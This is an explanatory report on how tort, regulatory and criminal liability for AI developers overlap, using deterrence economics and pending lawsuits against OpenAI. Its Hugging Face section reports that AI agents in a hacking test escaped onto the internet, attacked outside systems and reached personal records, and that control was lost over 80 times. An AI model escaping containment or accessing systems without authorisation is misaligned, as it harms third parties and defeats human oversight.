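# Coordinating tort, regulatory and criminal liability for AI developers

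## What are the overlapping regimes, and what counts as too much or too little deterrence?

When an AI system causes harm, the company that developed it can face several kinds of legal action at once. People who were harmed can sue for compensation under tort law, the part of private law that deals with injuries outside contracts. A regulator or a state attorney general can seek a civil penalty, which is money paid to a government for breaking a rule. A prosecutor can bring criminal charges, and a conviction can mean a fine or, for individuals, prison. Lawyers treat tort, regulatory and criminal liability as separate regimes. Each has its own procedure, and whoever sets a sanction under one regime generally does not have to consider what the company has already paid under another.

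Developers respond to the total they expect to pay across all the regimes. If it is very low, they may skimp on safety, and if it is very high, they may abandon products that would have done far more good than harm. Any plan for coordinating the regimes therefore needs some idea of how much a developer should expect to pay in total when something goes wrong.

OpenAI's situation in Florida illustrates the overlap. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued the company in June 2026, after two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly put questions to ChatGPT while planning their crimes (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). Uthmeier had already begun a probe of the company and widened it to possible criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). Private plaintiffs have also filed three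 suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss them, arguing, among other things, that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

### The three regimes

The usual American pattern looks like this, with plenty of exceptions from statute to statute.

| | Tort | Civil penalty | Criminal law |
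|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | The injured person or their family | A regulator or attorney general | A public prosecutor |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Usually more likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Fault or intent | Usually negligence (a lack of reasonable care); none under strict liability | Varies; often the breach alone is enough | Usually a guilty state of mind |
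| Sanction | Compensation for the loss, sometimes punitive damages on top | A sum per violation, often with an order to stop | Fine, prison or probation |
| Who receives the money | The victim | Usually the government | The government, though courts can order restitution to victims |

The regimes also differ in timing. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compares them in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003). A tort suit has to wait for harm, while regulators and prosecutors can also act against dangerous conduct that hurt nobody. A hotel owner who opens without the sprinklers a safety rule requires owes a fine even if there is never a fire. Economists would call that fine an act-based sanction, and damages awarded after a fire a harm-based one.

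Civil penalties can have little to do with compensation. In the Supreme Court's *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), Chief Justice Roberts noted that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, can levy up to $725,000 per violation even when no investor has lost money. The agency has no duty to pass the money on to victims. The Court concluded that such penalties serve to punish or deter, so a defendant has a right to a jury when the agency seeks them for securities fraud.

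The regimes can apply to the same conduct. Shavell observes that most crimes that cause harm are also torts, and a company that has complied with a safety regulation generally cannot use that as a complete defence when a victim sues. Suppose a developer releases a model after its own tests showed a serious danger. That decision could be negligence, a breach of a reporting or testing rule, and (for example, if someone lied about the tests) a crime. AI-specific statutes, such as the European Union's AI Act, add their own penalties.

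### The economic aim

Economists tend to ask what all these sanctions do to behaviour. The approach goes back to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, and writers such as Gary Becker and Guido Calabresi revived it in the 1960s. Applied to accidents, the aim is to keep the total cost as low as possible, where the total includes both the harm that happens and the money people spend on preventing it. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), Shavell expresses this as choosing x to minimise

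x + p(x)H

Here x is what the developer spends on precaution, which economists also call care. It includes anything the developer gives up to make harm less likely, such as an engineer's salary, a delayed launch or a feature left out. H is the size of the harm in money, and p(x) is the chance that the harm happens at that level of precaution. This chance falls as x rises.

In an invented example structured like one of Shavell's, a developer is about to release a model that could cause $100m of harm, and it has four options.

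| Safeguards | Cost of precaution | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $10m | $10m |
| Basic | $2m | 5% | $5m | $7m |
| Strong | $4m | 2% | $2m | $6m |
| Extreme | $9m | 1% | $1m | $10m |

Strong safeguards are best. Basic safeguards cost $2m and reduce expected harm by $5m. Strong safeguards cost another $2m and reduce it by $3m more. Extreme safeguards cost a further $5m but reduce it by only another $1m, so requiring them loses society $4m.

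Some readers will dislike this result because it leaves a one-in-fifty chance of a $100m harm when the developer could have halved that chance by spending another $5m. An economist would reply that the $5m would do more good almost anywhere else. Whether that reply is acceptable depends a lot on how well the $100m figure captures the harm, which is open to serious disagreement when the harm involves deaths or national-scale damage.

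Under strict liability, a developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. If it pays exactly H each time, its expected cost is x + p(x)H. This is the same sum that society wants to minimise, so the developer chooses strong safeguards out of self-interest. If it can adjust its spending continuously, it stops where −p′(x)H = 1, the point at which the last dollar of precaution prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

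Under this rule, a court must measure the harm, but it need not work out which safeguards were available, what they cost or how well they would have worked. That is an advantage because developers understand the technology much better than judges do.

### When the developer expects to pay more or less than the harm

In practice a developer rarely expects to pay exactly H. Let T stand for the total it expects to pay, on average, each time the harm happens, whoever collects the money. A $200m judgment that comes half the time adds $100m to T. (Adding up sanctions from several regimes is harder than this makes it sound, because one case often sets off another.) The developer then minimises x + p(x)T, and its expected bill in millions of dollars, with T also in millions, is:

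- 0.10T with no safeguards
- 2 + 0.05T with basic safeguards
- 4 + 0.02T with strong safeguards
- 9 + 0.01T with extreme safeguards

The developer chooses the level of safeguards that costs it least. No safeguards and basic safeguards cost it the same when 0.10T = 2 + 0.05T, which gives T = $40m. By the same calculation, it switches from basic to strong safeguards at about $67m and from strong to extreme at $500m.

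| Expected payment per harm, T | What the developer chooses | Total cost to society | Level of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $40m | None | $10m | Far too low |
| $40m to about $67m | Basic | $7m | Too low |
| About $67m to $500m | Strong | $6m | Right |
| Above $500m | Extreme | $10m | Too high |

Under-deterrence means that the developer expects to pay so little that it takes less care than is best for society, or does more of a risky activity than is best. Over-deterrence means that the developer wastes money on precautions, or gives up activities that were worth more than they cost. Shavell draws the same line in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (2003). When a sanction is below the harm, people sometimes do things that cause more harm than benefit, and when it is above the harm, under strict liability, it has what he calls a "chilling effect" on desirable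 acts.

The size of a penalty can mislead, because deterrence also depends on how often the penalty is imposed. If the authorities impose a $100m penalty for a $100m harm only three times in ten, and nobody else collects anything, T is $30m and the developer installs no safeguards at all. The textbook remedy, which Shavell (2008) sets out in *Liability for Accidents*, is to set damages equal to the harm divided by the chance of being held liable. If injurers pay only half the time, damages of $200m bring T back to $100m.

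That remedy fails when the developer does not have $200m. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) point out in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that a fine cannot exceed what the offender owns, so it will deter too little when the offender's wealth is less than the harm. In the example, a start-up with $50m can never face a T above $50m, so it stops at basic safeguards however large the judgment. T can also be too high, most obviously when several regimes each try to recover the full harm.

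The developer would make the correct choice, strong safeguards, if T were anywhere from a third below the harm to nearly five times the harm. This range is wide partly because the developer has only four options. If spending could vary continuously, any gap between T and H would change the level of care at least a little, and care is only one of the things a developer decides.

### Care and activity level

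A developer also decides how much of a risky activity to do, such as how many models to train and release, and for how many uses. Economists call this the activity level. A driver takes care by slowing down on bends and lowers the activity level by making fewer trips. Even perfect safeguards for each release do not determine how many releases there should be.

In the running example, each release with strong safeguards costs society $6m, of which $4m is precaution and $2m is expected harm, so only releases worth more than $6m should go ahead. When T is $100m, the developer's expected bill is also $6m, so it goes ahead with the right releases. If T rises to $300m, the developer still chooses strong safeguards, but its bill rises to $4m plus 2% of $300m, or $10m. It will then shelve a release worth $8m, and society loses the $2m it would have gained. If T is $80m, the bill is $5.6m, and the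 developer will go ahead with a release worth $5.8m even though it costs society $6m. The wide margin for error in T therefore applies only to care, and any gap between T and H, in either direction, starts to distort activity.

(This arithmetic treats the developer's gain as the whole gain from a release. If users enjoy a lot of value that they never pay for, a developer facing a T of exactly $100m will already drop some releases that society would have wanted.)

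The choice of liability rule also affects activity levels. The example simplifies by assuming strict liability, since the ordinary rule is negligence. Under negligence, a developer pays for harm only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), Shavell notes that courts generally apply strict liability only to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, and he thinks the second condition is a mistake.

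Suppose the court correctly sets the standard of care at strong safeguards. A developer that meets it owes no damages, so each release costs it $4m instead of the $6m that society bears, and releases worth between $4m and $6m go ahead when they should not. Shavell's 2002 account illustrates the same problem with an injurer who ought to carry out an activity twice but does it three times under negligence and four times with no liability. His 2008 article adds that the problem affects anything courts would find hard to write into the standard of care, such as research and development. By that logic, a developer could run every pre-release test that a court would look for and still put too little into long-term safety research.

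A badly chosen T distorts care less under negligence. The developer in the example would adopt strong safeguards once T passed $40m, because doing so would eliminate its liability, and no T, however large, would lead it to adopt extreme ones. This holds only if courts judge care accurately. Shavell warns that if a developer worries a court may wrongly find it negligent, damages above the harm can lead to excessive care. Courts have little experience with AI safeguards, so this worry would be understandable.

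### What the model leaves out

The model treats liability only as a way of influencing behaviour, not as a way of compensating victims. Shavell defends this by pointing out that, by several estimates, the liability system spends a dollar or more on lawyers, litigants' time and other expenses for every dollar a victim receives. If compensation were the only purpose, he argues, insurance would do the job more cheaply. This argument is good where victims have insurance or a government provides it, but weaker where they have neither and can only get paid by suing.

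Fairness is missing too. Many people believe that a wrongdoer owes repair to the person wronged, an idea legal philosophers call corrective justice. Shavell accepts in the 2002 work that it has "substantial importance to individuals", and says he leaves it out mostly for analytical convenience. He discusses retribution, the idea that offenders deserve punishment whatever its effects, separately in his work on criminal law, along with prison's role in keeping dangerous people away from others.

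The idea of over-deterrence also assumes that the gains from harmful conduct count for something. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that some writers doubt these gains should always count, and they agree that excluding them would call for more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence. If society gives no weight to what a company gains by faking its safety tests, for example, then penalties for faking them can be too high only if they also frighten honest companies.

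Many lawyers go further and reject deterrence as the sole aim, or even the main one. Ernest Weinrib holds that tort law is about putting right a wrong between two particular parties, and that treating it as a tool for some outside goal misunderstands it. Criminal lawyers often say something similar about the public condemnation that comes with a conviction. On this view, damages and a criminal fine for the same act serve different purposes, so it would be wrong to reduce the fine because the victims have already been compensated, even if the total far exceeded H.

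## Which penalties can an AI developer face today, and what happens when several apply at once?

An AI developer can face penalties under new statutes written for AI, which mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, and under much older laws that apply to every business, such as the rules against misleading consumers. The suits now pending against OpenAI rest mainly on the older laws.

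### Statutes written for AI

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500m in annual revenue. Such a company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and avoid misleading statements about the risks. *California Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (California Legislature, 2025) penalizes four failures: not publishing or sending a required document, making a prohibited statement, not reporting an incident, and not following the company's own plan. The penalty is up to $1m per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. Employees can also sue if a company retaliates against them for raising safety concerns, according to the law firm Steptoe in *California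 Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

These sanctions are act-based, so a developer that ignores its own plan owes a penalty even if nobody gets hurt, and one that follows its plan owes nothing under SB 53 even if it causes a disaster. The penalties are also small next to the harms lawmakers had in mind. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1bn in damage. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1m, a thousandth of that sum. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, an earlier draft allowed $10m, and lawmakers narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

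New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties but starts on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The state's attorney general will then be able to seek up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for each later one. Legislators cut these maximums from $10m and $30m, bringing them closer to California's, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The preamble to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* says developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but the maximum penalties do not vary with the scale of the risk.

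The European Union's AI Act ties its fines to a company's worldwide turnover, meaning its total annual sales, which makes the maximums far larger. Under Article 99, national authorities can fine a company up to €35m or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher, for practices the Act prohibits, such as manipulating people in ways that cause them serious harm. Most other breaches carry up to €15m or 3%, and giving the authorities incorrect information carries up to €7.5m or 1%. These provisions have applied since August 2025, but many of the duties they enforce start later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring.

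Article 101 matters more to companies like OpenAI because it covers general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, if they break the rules intentionally or negligently. For a company with €20bn in turnover, the maximum fine is €600m, several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation.

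The EU has also revised its Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law. The new version applies to products that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the maker was careless, and it expressly covers software, including AI systems. It does not cap damages. Claimants can recover for death, injury, damage to private property and destruction of data they hold for private purposes. Only individuals can claim, so a company whose servers an AI system damaged would have to use another law.

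### Older law that reaches AI developers

Every American state has a statute against deceptive business practices, and its attorney general can usually seek a penalty for each violation. The maximum per violation is $2,500 in California, $10,000 in Florida and $40,000 in Iowa. These sums are small for a large company, but the total can be large when there are many violations. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302m against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

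California's version, the Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. "Unlawful" covers violations of any other law, so a company that breaks another statute can breach the Unfair Competition Law at the same time. Private plaintiffs can also sue under it, but only for an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) or the return of their own money, not for damages or civil penalties.

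Public nuisance, an older idea, covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with something the whole public shares, such as safe roads or clean water. A government can ask a court to order abatement, which means ending the danger, sometimes by paying to clean it up. No fixed cap applies, and courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. California used it against paint companies over lead in houses, and three of them settled for $305m in 2019. Two years later, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465m judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law does not extend to making and selling a prescription drug. A state attorney general suing an AI developer for public nuisance would cite the California case, while the developer would cite the Oklahoma ruling.

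Ordinary tort law has no general cap on compensation either. Injured people can sue a developer for negligence or under product liability, which covers defective products and often requires no proof of carelessness. But product liability applies only to products, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is one. In negligence cases, courts also tend to refuse damages for financial losses that do not result from injury or property damage. That limit matters for hacking, where most of the cost may be staff time.

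| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | State attorney general | $1m per violation | Since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | State attorney general | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | National authorities | €35m or 7% of turnover for prohibited practices, less for other breaches | Since August 2025 |
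| EU AI Act, Article 101 | European Commission | €15m or 3% of turnover | Since August 2026 |
| State consumer-protection law | State attorneys general, and private plaintiffs for some remedies | Varies; $2,500 per violation in California | Yes |
| Public nuisance | Mainly governments | No fixed cap | Yes |
| Revised Product Liability Directive (EU) | Injured individuals | Full loss | Products sold after 9 December 2026 |
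| Negligence and product liability (US) | Injured people and firms | Full loss, sometimes punitive damages | Yes |

Few of these laws stop the others from applying. SB 53 makes its duties cumulative with those under other laws, and the Unfair Competition Law has a similar clause for its penalties. However, Article 99 of the EU AI Act requires a national authority setting a fine to consider whether other authorities have already fined the company for the same act. No equivalent rule covers penalties imposed by both California and Iowa, or by either state and the EU.

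### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) running on those models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

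State officials acted first. In August the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, demanding that the company preserve its records and halt its internal hacking tests. Halting the tests would also have deprived OpenAI of one way to find out how dangerous its models were. One of the 15, Alabama's Steve Marshall, then issued a subpoena, Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Marshall wants to know whether OpenAI broke the state's consumer-protection law by failing to secure its products, and has alleged a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would give governments a technical report. It said the tests had affected four victims in total.

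Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal non-profit, filed the first lawsuit on 29 September. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law by knowingly causing its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and that this violation was also an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Whether hacking law fits an attack that no employee ordered is a hard question. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, describes a second theory, that OpenAI's business is unfair because other people bear the cost of its unsafe decisions. In economic terms, the complaint is that T, the total a developer expects to pay when the harm happens, is less than H, the harm itself.

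LASST is seeking an injunction against unauthorised access to computers, not damages. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the injunction would cover OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face is not a party to the lawsuit. To show that it has a right to sue, LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident. The link between that loss and the attack is rather weak, and OpenAI will probably challenge it. An OpenAI spokesperson called the attack "a serious incident" that the company had acted on, and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

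LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, under which a defendant cannot escape liability by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. This removes the most obvious defence in a case about agents that nobody told to attack, but OpenAI can still argue, for example, that the attack was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly to blame.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI, using the same outside lawyers and large identical passages. The main allegation, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety for products that were harmful, especially to children. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT's Safety* (Nagle, 2026) similarly describes an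 alleged concealment of risks. The Hugging Face attack has a smaller part. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about it to support the charge that the company's agents can commit computer crimes or act against a user's wishes, and Iowa makes OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents a separate count.

Four advocacy groups sued on 12 November, this time naming Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. Their lawyers include LASST and Gerstein Harrow, a law firm that also worked on the September suit. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face attack and alleges thousands of similar events across the industry. The groups want to halt further development, a much broader aim than LASST's, as the headline of LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) suggests. They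 too ask only for an injunction.

### California's suit

California had been investigating since August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without the safeguards it puts on released models, missed signs in earlier weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public by claiming that its tests were strictly controlled. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents.

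Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the targets Bonta names, including the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. In some cases, Bonta alleges, agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. Because the figure reportedly comes from OpenAI, the two sides may argue less about the total than about what qualifies as a loss of control and how many incidents hurt anyone.

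OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that the company had "undertaken an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity", meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. He added that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The advocacy groups' decision to sue five companies gives him some support. But the fact that other labs have the same problem is a weak legal defence, because American courts have accepted since the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, which concerned tugboats without working radios, that a whole industry can be careless.

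Bonta is asking for an injunction, abatement of the alleged public nuisance, penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and disgorgement (handing over gains from the wrongdoing). The amount of money at stake depends almost entirely on what a court counts as a violation. If each of the 80 or so losses of control counted once, the maximum penalty would be about $200,000. If the court instead counted each Californian whom OpenAI had misled, and there were a million, the maximum would be $2.5bn. The state has good reason to prefer the second method, which fits its Unfair Competition Law claim about misleading statements. A judge can also set the penalty well below the maximum.

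Bonta does not cite SB 53, the state's AI safety statute, on the front page of the complaint. One possible reason is that SB 53 requires a loss of control to be reported when it causes death or injury, and nobody alleges that anyone was physically hurt at Hugging Face. The allegation that OpenAI broke its internal policies comes close to another SB 53 violation, failing to follow a published safety plan. But those policies may not be the published plan, and Bonta may be waiting for the records he says OpenAI has withheld.

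European regulators might also struggle to use the AI Act here. It largely exempts testing done before a company puts a model on the market, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that a test that spills onto the public internet counts as real-world testing. The larger fines in the table above may therefore be unavailable for the best-known loss-of-control incident so far.

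### The suits over ChatGPT's users

OpenAI faces separate claims about how its chatbot affects users. Florida sued the company and Altman personally on 1 June, the month before the attack. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's office alleges that ChatGPT has aided mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and collected children's data without their parents' oversight.

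Florida's suit against OpenAI combines claims a regulator would bring with claims an injured person would bring. Its ten counts include consumer protection, public nuisance, negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), and it seeks damages, disgorgement and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. In late September the state also asked the court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. With the state's criminal probe and the private suits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI already faces at least the threat of tort, regulatory and criminal liability for that one event.

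Eleven states have now sued OpenAI, including the eight from October, California and Texas. Texas's consumer-protection case, which also names Altman, alleges that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). A wider coalition of attorneys general had already demanded documents in June, when OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*). The Canadian province of British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT.

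Private plaintiffs are also suing. On 14 October, the litigation group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four suits in San Francisco for people whom OpenAI's products allegedly harmed. These follow about a dozen earlier suits in California's state courts, many of which are now part of a single coordinated proceeding, No. 5431. The group expects the new suits to join it. This coordination puts related cases before one judge, which saves effort and makes inconsistent rulings less likely, but it covers only cases in California's state courts.

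A class action over children's data started a day earlier in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs are two children in Hawaii, aged 12 and 16, whose mother is suing on their behalf and wants to represent children nationwide. She alleges that ChatGPT's terms of use are void for minors, so OpenAI had no right to the data it took from them. The plaintiffs seek restitution, the return of what OpenAI gained, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports that they also want a share of the company. Montana is also suing OpenAI over data collection, under its state privacy law. OpenAI could therefore owe restitution to a child in Montana and also face a state penalty for collecting that child's data.

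No single judge will hear all of these cases, because the federal procedure for gathering related federal cases in one place does not cover suits in state courts. Florida expressly disclaimed any federal claim in its complaint, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court. As of early December, cases with overlapping facts are pending in at least eleven state court systems and in federal court. Florida's case, the first brought by a state attorney general, is only six months old, which is early for litigation of this size.

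### Who claims for what

Several of the claims in the Hugging Face case cover the same conduct, but they do not all add up in the same way. Injunctions tend to overlap rather than accumulate. If three courts order OpenAI to keep its agents off other people's computers, it can obey all three orders with one set of safeguards. If the orders differ, OpenAI would have to follow the strictest, and a ban on new models would cost it far more than better containment. An injunction also lets the court choose the precautions instead of the developer, so the court has to know enough to choose well.

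Monetary liability does accumulate. California wants both penalties and disgorgement for the same alleged deception, and the Unfair Competition Law allows both. Other states could then seek penalties for the same statements on behalf of their own residents. There is no double counting if each state claims only for the people it represents, but there is if California claims profits from customers everywhere by arguing that OpenAI made the misleading statements in San Francisco. A Des Moines subscriber's $20 a month might then count in California, where the alleged deception happened, and again in Iowa, where the subscriber lives.

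The table covers the alleged harms from the attack and from OpenAI's other losses of control. "Nobody" means that no plaintiff in the suits described above is asking for compensation.

| Alleged harm | Who claims, and for what | Could the same harm count twice? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of more attacks on other people's systems | LASST and the four advocacy groups (injunctions); California (injunction and abatement); Iowa (separate count on agent testing) | Yes, mainly through overlapping or conflicting orders |
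| Misleading statements about safety | California (penalties and disgorgement); the eight states, mostly about ChatGPT | Yes, if one state counts another's residents, or if penalties and disgorgement cover the same gain |
| Unauthorised access to Hugging Face | LASST (injunction, through the Unfair Competition Law) | Possibly, if California also treats it as an unlawful practice |
| LASST's diverted staff and money | LASST, only to show its right to sue | No |
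| Hugging Face's own losses | Nobody | No |
| Losses of other organisations that agents entered | Nobody | No |
| Exposure of people's personal records | Nobody; California cites it as evidence | No |
| Extra security spending by everyone else | Nobody; California and LASST both complain about it | No |

The middle column leaves out the parties with the most direct losses. Hugging Face may well have reasons not to sue, since it is a small company in the same industry as OpenAI and could settle privately. California's computer-crime law gives the owner of a hacked system three years from the attack or its discovery to sue for compensation, including the cost of checking for damage. If that law applies to OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face could sue as late as the summer of 2029, quite possibly after the states have settled or won.

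## When do penalties from several regimes add up to too much?

If the states win penalties from OpenAI, and Hugging Face later wins compensation from it, OpenAI will pay both. Whether that is too much depends on how the sum of the payments, each weighted by its probability, compares with the harm.

### The total expected sanction

T, the total a developer expects to pay each time the harm happens, breaks down like this:

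T = p₁S₁ + p₂S₂ + … + pₙSₙ + R

S₁ is the sanction under one regime, and p₁ is the chance that the regime imposes it once the harm has happened. The next terms are defined in the same way for the other regimes. R is the average profit lost when customers, staff or investors leave because the company's reputation has suffered. R deters in the same way as a fine, although nobody orders the company to pay it.

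Suppose a model causes $100m of harm, and its developer then faces these invented risks.

| Source | Chance | Size | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims' lawsuits | 50% | $100m | $50m |
| Home state's civil penalty | 40% | $50m | $20m |
| Other states' civil penalties | 30% | $50m | $15m |
| Criminal fine | 5% | $100m | $5m |
| Lost business | 100% | $20m | $20m |
| Total | | | $110m |

If everything in the table happened, the developer would lose $320m, more than three times the harm. Its expected loss is $110m, slightly more than the harm. Without the lost business, it would be $90m, slightly less than the harm. So whether the sanctions are excessive in this example depends on the lost business, which no court controls.

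Penalties for breaking a rule need a separate term because they can apply even when no harm occurs. If A(x) is the average penalty for rule-breaking at precaution level x, the developer minimises x + p(x)T + A(x). A(x) is zero for a developer that obeys the rules, so this term adds nothing to the cost of a compliant launch beyond the cost of complying.

The ideal T is also a little below H. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) shows that the best expected fine is somewhat less than the harm when catching offenders costs money. If the expected fine is slightly below the harm, the only additional people who offend are those who gain almost as much from the act as it costs everyone else. Society therefore loses almost nothing from their acts, and it saves on enforcement.

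### The multiplier rule and the double correction

Economists' textbook remedy for patchy enforcement is the multiplier rule, which sets damages at the harm divided by the chance of liability. American courts can apply it through punitive damages, meaning damages above the victim's loss. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award these if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. They recognise another possible reason, to take away gains that society gives no weight to, such as a malicious person's pleasure in hurting someone.

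When courts set punitive damages, they consider factors such as how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is, which Polinsky and Shavell think conflicts with deterrence. They also doubt that punitive damages against a corporation punish the right people, since shareholders and customers often bear the cost while the culpable employees do not.

On this view, the case for punitive damages against an AI developer depends largely on the kind of harm. There may be little need for a multiplier if a model shuts down a power grid and investigators trace the failure within a day, but much more if agents quietly enter other people's servers. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only because Hugging Face told it, and less alert victims might never notice. Developers can also escape liability for harms that everybody knows about. The families of people killed in a shooting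 may know that the gunman used ChatGPT and still be unable to prove that it made a difference.

When two bodies separately apply the multiplier rule, the developer expects to pay for the harm twice, even if each body applies the rule correctly. Suppose victims win half the time, so the court awards $200m for a $100m harm. The developer then expects to pay $100m, and T equals H. If a regulator that also succeeds half the time does the same calculation and fines the developer $200m, that adds another $100m in expectation, and T becomes $200m. If n bodies did this, T would be n times H.

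The correction has to apply to the whole sum, so that p₁S₁ + p₂S₂ + R = H. In the example, with no loss of reputation, the court and the regulator could each charge $100m with no multiplier, or the court could charge $200m and the regulator nothing. If the developer also loses $20m of business each time, the two sanctions need to cost it only $80m on average.

It is hard to say how often double correction happens. Legislatures usually set fixed maximums for civil penalties, and SB 53's limit of $1m per violation leaves little room for any correction. Double correction is more plausible when juries in several states award punitive damages for the same conduct, or when several states each count millions of violations.

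### Stacking under strict liability

In the running example, a model could cause $100m of harm, and strong safeguards are the best choice for society. When T is $200m, the developer still chooses strong safeguards, but a launch costs the developer $8m and society only $6m, so the developer drops projects worth between $6m and $8m. The next table shows what happens as more regimes each make the developer expect to pay for the full harm.

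| Regimes charging the full harm | T | Safeguards chosen | Developer's cost per launch | Worthwhile launches dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100m | Strong | $6m | None |
| 2 | $200m | Strong | $8m | Those worth $6m to $8m |
| 3 | $300m | Strong | $10m | Those worth $6m to $10m |
| 4 | $400m | Strong | $12m | Those worth $6m to $12m |
| 6 | $600m | Extreme | $15m | Those worth $6m to $15m |

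Stacked penalties push the developer into wasteful precautions only when more than five regimes apply, but they stop useful projects even when far fewer apply. An outsider would have trouble seeing this, because the products that launch have exactly the right safeguards and nobody records the ones that companies decided against.

The loss to society grows faster than the excess of T over H. When T is $200m, the developer drops a project worth $7m that would have left society only $1m better off. If projects are spread evenly by value, raising T from $200m to $300m doubles both the number of worthwhile projects the developer drops and the average loss on each, so the total loss quadruples. A small overlap between regimes therefore causes little loss, but a large one can cause a great deal. The same arithmetic applies when T is below H, where the loss comes from launches that should not have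 happened.

### Stacking under a clear negligence standard

If every regime punishes only carelessness, and everyone knows that strong safeguards count as careful, a developer that installs them owes nothing. Raising T for its careless rivals from $200m to $2bn would not change its behavior.

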